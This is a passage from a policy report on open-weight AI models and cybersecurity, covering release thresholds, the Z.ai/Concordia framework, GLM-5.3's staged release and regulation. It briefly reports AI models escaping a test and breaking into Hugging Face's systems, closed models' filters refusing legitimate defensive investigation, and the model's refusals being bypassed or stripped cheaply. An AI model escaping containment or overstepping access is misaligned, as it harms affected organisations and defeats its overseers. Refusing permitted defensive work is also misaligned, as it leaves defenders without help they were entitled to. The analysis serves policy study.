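On October 30, after the PHP flaws and the Firefox experiment, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert said "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. Lambert still thought the Firefox exploit showed how many things have to go right for an attacker before anyone gets hurt.

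Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree less than it first appears. Both expect a difficult period, and they differ mostly over how bad it will get and whether ordinary people will notice.

### What defenders do with open-weight models

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, presents this as a case where the safeguards on American models failed the defenders. Someone investigating a break-in has to ask a model about malicious code and stolen passwords, and a filter can easily mistake those questions for an attack.

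Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. One successful investigation shows that an open-weight model can help a capable security team, but not that most victims have such a team. The attackers in this case were also closed models.

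The Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, used both closed and open-weight models during the PHP emergency. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, then used local models to run simulated attacks before deploying them. Kahle didn't say why they divided the work this way, but it may be because a closed model might have refused to attack a website, even for the site's owner, while no provider could have stopped a local one.

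Privacy is another reason to use an open-weight model. When a company asks a model to search its network for weaknesses, the results could help an attacker break in, so the company may not want a copy on somebody else's server. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, lists data privacy, lower costs and greater control as the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models, but warns that many of these organisations neglect the risks of running one.

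Open weights may be the only way for small organisations to get a model this good at hacking. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those a closed-model company selects. Saxe agrees that defenders need wider access, but wants them to have the best closed models as well, even if some attackers also gain access. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe access can be limited to well-meaning users.

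A small team without Mythos is at a much greater disadvantage in building exploits than in recognising flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Building exploits matters for defence too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Without one, a volunteer may spend hours checking false alarms.

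### Who gains more, and when

Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. The answer probably changes over time.

Over the next year or so, attackers will have an advantage wherever fixes arrive slowly. They can use an exploit the day they build it, but a fix protects users only after a developer writes and releases it and the users install it. Models can help developers write fixes faster, but they don't remove delays in installation, such as waiting for a company to restart its servers.

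Over several years, defenders may do better. A fixed flaw stays fixed for everyone who updates, and developers can check new code before attackers see it. The best evidence comes from curl, a very widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited. Its developers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. With enough checking, other software might have as few detectable flaws, though most projects get far less attention than curl and new code keeps introducing flaws.

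How publishing the weights changes this balance depends on the defender. A large software company probably loses overall, because it can already use the best closed models. An open-weight model gives it some privacy and freedom from refusals, but gives attackers a capable model that nobody can take away from them. A volunteer project outside the restricted programmes gains more, because it gets a tool it couldn't otherwise have, but only if somebody has time to fix the flaws the tool finds. A clinic with an old server that nobody updates gets no benefit, and more people can attack it.

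## How developers and governments decide on release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't give them to a volunteer project and keep them from people who would attack a clinic, so it has to decide once for everybody. Much of the debate is about the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer should keep the weights private, and whether that threshold should be lower than the one for a closed model.

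### The case for a stricter threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower, because a closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans absorb some of the risk. A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a model brings benefits worth *B* and would do harm worth *H* if nothing stopped people from misusing it. If a closed model's safeguards prevent a share *s* of that harm, releasing the model is worthwhile when:

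closed: *H* < *B* ÷ (1 − *s*)

open: *H* < *B*

If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm a closed model would otherwise cause, that model can be ten times as dangerous as an open one before its risks outweigh its benefits.

Publishing the weights can also increase the benefits, for example by letting small security teams use the model. If the benefits triple, the open model's limit rises to 3*B*, still far below the closed model's 10*B*. But if the closed model's safeguards prevent only half the harm, its limit is 2*B*, and the open model could reasonably be allowed to be more dangerous than the closed one. The case for a stricter threshold for open models therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards work against real attackers, which nobody has measured. Tse and colleagues also accept that the threshold for open models could rise over time if outsiders find and report problems that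 the developer missed.

The fact that developers can't take weights back strengthens the case for caution, even when a model is probably safe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing a model brings benefits worth 15, and a 10% chance that it does harm worth 100. Publishing it at once has an expected value of:

0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5

Now suppose waiting reduces the benefits from 15 to 10, but tests during the wait reliably show whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes only if the model is safe, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the tests show nothing and the developer publishes anyway, the result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is worse than publishing immediately. These numbers are invented, but they show that a delay helps only if the developer learns something from it and is willing to change its decision.

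### If somebody else will publish anyway

Keeping weights private has drawbacks too. Outside researchers can't examine the model, small organisations have to ask a company for access, and a few laboratories keep control of a powerful technology. Developers can also argue that withholding weights achieves little, because a competitor will soon release a similar model.

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that within weeks of the eventual release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, people would soon have had a similarly capable open-weight model anyway.

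The argument was weaker for GLM-5.3. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so attackers had no equal substitute to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's. If Z.ai had never published its weights, it would have delayed attackers by roughly that long, and a software company that ships weekly updates could have sent out ten rounds of fixes in that time.

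The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because developers that would rather wait may publish if they expect all the others to. If every developer held back, open models would fall further behind closed ones than the 4 to 7 months AISI estimated in July. But a single company has little reason to be the first to hold back, and Zhang notes that competition and geopolitics both discourage restraint. In their 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also found that Meta had published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

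### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework in November 2026. They based it on an earlier one for advanced AI in general, many of whose rules assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or undo a release. Tse and colleagues replace those rules for open weights and ask developers to consider four things:

- *Deployment environment*: where people will run the model, and who will oversee it. A downloaded copy could end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom, in a country with any rules or none.
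- *Threat source*: who or what could cause harm. This covers the four tiers of attacker, from ordinary users to well-resourced teams, but also honest mistakes and unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning.
- *Enabling capability*: what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. The most important abilities are "bottlenecks", which largely determine whether an attack is possible. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is probably one.
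- *Societal resilience*: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. By this reasoning, GLM-5.3 was safer to publish in August, after months of repairs under Project Glasswing, than it would have been in April.

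The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the model's refusals or retrains it to do harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting sites | Releases it in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers it through an API while deciding about the weights |
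| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a developer moves a model to the red zone after publishing its weights, the developer can only ask others, such as hosting sites and the people who defend vulnerable systems, to respond.

The test for the green zone is demanding because it applies to the worst version somebody could make from the weights, but the framework gives no number for it. The framework calls for a lower threshold for open weights without specifying how much lower. Its "red lines", the outcomes it defines as unacceptable, come from the earlier framework. It leaves developers to weigh the four dimensions in a "holistic judgment", so two companies could choose different zones based on the same exploit scores.

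One of those companies could be Z.ai, which develops the kind of model the framework covers and employs three of the framework's eight named contributors. Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing weights. The framework does recommend worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning, and retesting after any major change in how the developer trains or releases the model. But a developer could follow all of this advice and still judge its own results too generously.

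Tse and colleagues' framework recommends the strictest checks, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for models well below them. A developer whose models always stay a few months behind the best closed ones would therefore never need the strictest checks. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have changed the right threshold.

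### What the delay of GLM-5.3 achieved

The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. In a post quoted by traeai, the company wrote that the model's hacking skills could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks", and that selected security partners would evaluate it first.

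Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so this praise didn't come from a neutral observer.

The delay turned out to be 11 days, which was not unusual for a Chinese model:

| Model | Launch | Weights | Gap |
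|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 13 | June 16 | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 (planned) | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | August 25 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 (planned) | 12 days |

Z.ai waited 11 days to release the weights of GLM-5.3, eight days longer than it had with GLM-5.2. But dates from UK AISI and CAISI imply that Moonshot also waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and if Wagner is right, Moonshot hadn't publicly justified that wait on safety grounds. A company may also want to sell access for a while before others can host the model. While Z.ai was holding back the weights, it offered GLM-5.3 through its API and on subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So people other than the security partners were using the model before its weights came out.

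CAISI, Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute have since confirmed that Z.ai had good reason to worry about the model's hacking skill.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is in the weights. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own service.

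Even the refusals trained into the weights gave little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. Pogorelec reports that the published model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Z.ai had said the safeguards should allow authorised security testing, so some of this compliance may be intentional, but a model usually can't distinguish authorised tests from unauthorised ones. The safeguards may have been even weaker on August 14, but without the same tests on that version, there is no way to know whether the delay improved them.

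Defenders didn't gain much time from the 11-day delay either. A fix that takes a week to ship and two more weeks to install would not have reached users by then, whereas Project Glasswing's partners had four and a half months. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But the models must have found these flaws before the delay began, because Z.ai opened its website listing them on August 14.

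It is also unclear whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Z.ai gave an approximate date for releasing the weights before its partners had finished testing. Tse and colleagues write that the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, but they cite Z.ai's August 14 announcement, in which the company could only describe its plans.

Z.ai's delay set a useful precedent. The company has publicly accepted that a model can be too good at hacking to publish on launch day, so customers and governments can ask it to wait longer next time.

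### Options between closed and open

A developer has several choices besides keeping the weights private forever and giving them to everyone:

| Option | What the developer still controls | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, with the weights published last | Copying, modification, price, monitoring and patching | Until it publishes the weights |
| Hosted access for vetted users | The same five things | As long as nobody steals or leaks the weights |
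| Controlled download for approved users | Who gets the first copies | Until one recipient passes them on |
| A weaker or filtered public version, with the full model kept private | All five for the full model, none for the public one | For the full model, as long as it stays private |

*Staged release* gives the developer time to test the model and to help defenders.

Anthropic chose *vetted access* for Mythos Preview. It offers the most control, but the developer also decides who counts as a defender, and a small team that it turns down has no alternative. Researchers may also need more than an API, since some studies require examining the weights directly.

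*Controlled download* gives approved people their own copies of a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day share some weights only with verified users, for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. Recipients can sign a contract, but once they have a copy, the developer can't see how they use it or stop them from modifying it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 20 organisations have a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 200 organisations it is about 87%. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

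*A weaker public version* can be a smaller model or one trained without hazardous material, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The public version stays weaker for longer if it is harder to retrain, but there is no result for hacking comparable to *Deep Ignorance*. A smaller model may also be more dangerous than expected for its size, as GLM-5.3-Flash's attack on Chrome showed.

Tse and colleagues mention two ideas that could eventually make this easier. A developer could train dangerous skills into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that people can run or modify the model only with its permission. That would give it some control over copies it had already released, but nobody has shown that it works for a leading model.

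### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers who publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the exemption, because its licence sets an extra condition for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

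The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model presumably has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also classify a model below that line this way. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion weights per token, so it would cross the training-compute threshold after about 42 trillion tokens of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, so it would cross the threshold after 16 trillion. Developers have trained several recent large models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold, while GLM-5.3 could be above or below it.

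The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Tse and colleagues attribute these requirements to the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

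The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which works only if the developer has kept the weights private.

Somebody who modifies a model can become legally responsible for it as a new provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at $1,200, which would buy 300 hours on one chip at $4 an hour. A third of the training time of gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, is 700,000 chip-hours. By that test, most people who make uncensored derivatives would not count as providers.

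### The United States and China

US federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary guidance. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, including its reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them. Zhang wrote in June 2026 that government bodies had recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but had no clear procedure for imposing them. The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 that month concerned access to a closed model.

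US policy on open models may be changing. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate such models. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage risks, but lets them decide whether to publish the weights.

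China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more specific advice. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their responsibilities, and state which uses they prohibit. This advice could help a company that wants to run GLM-5.3 safely, but an attacker can download the model and ignore the prohibitions.
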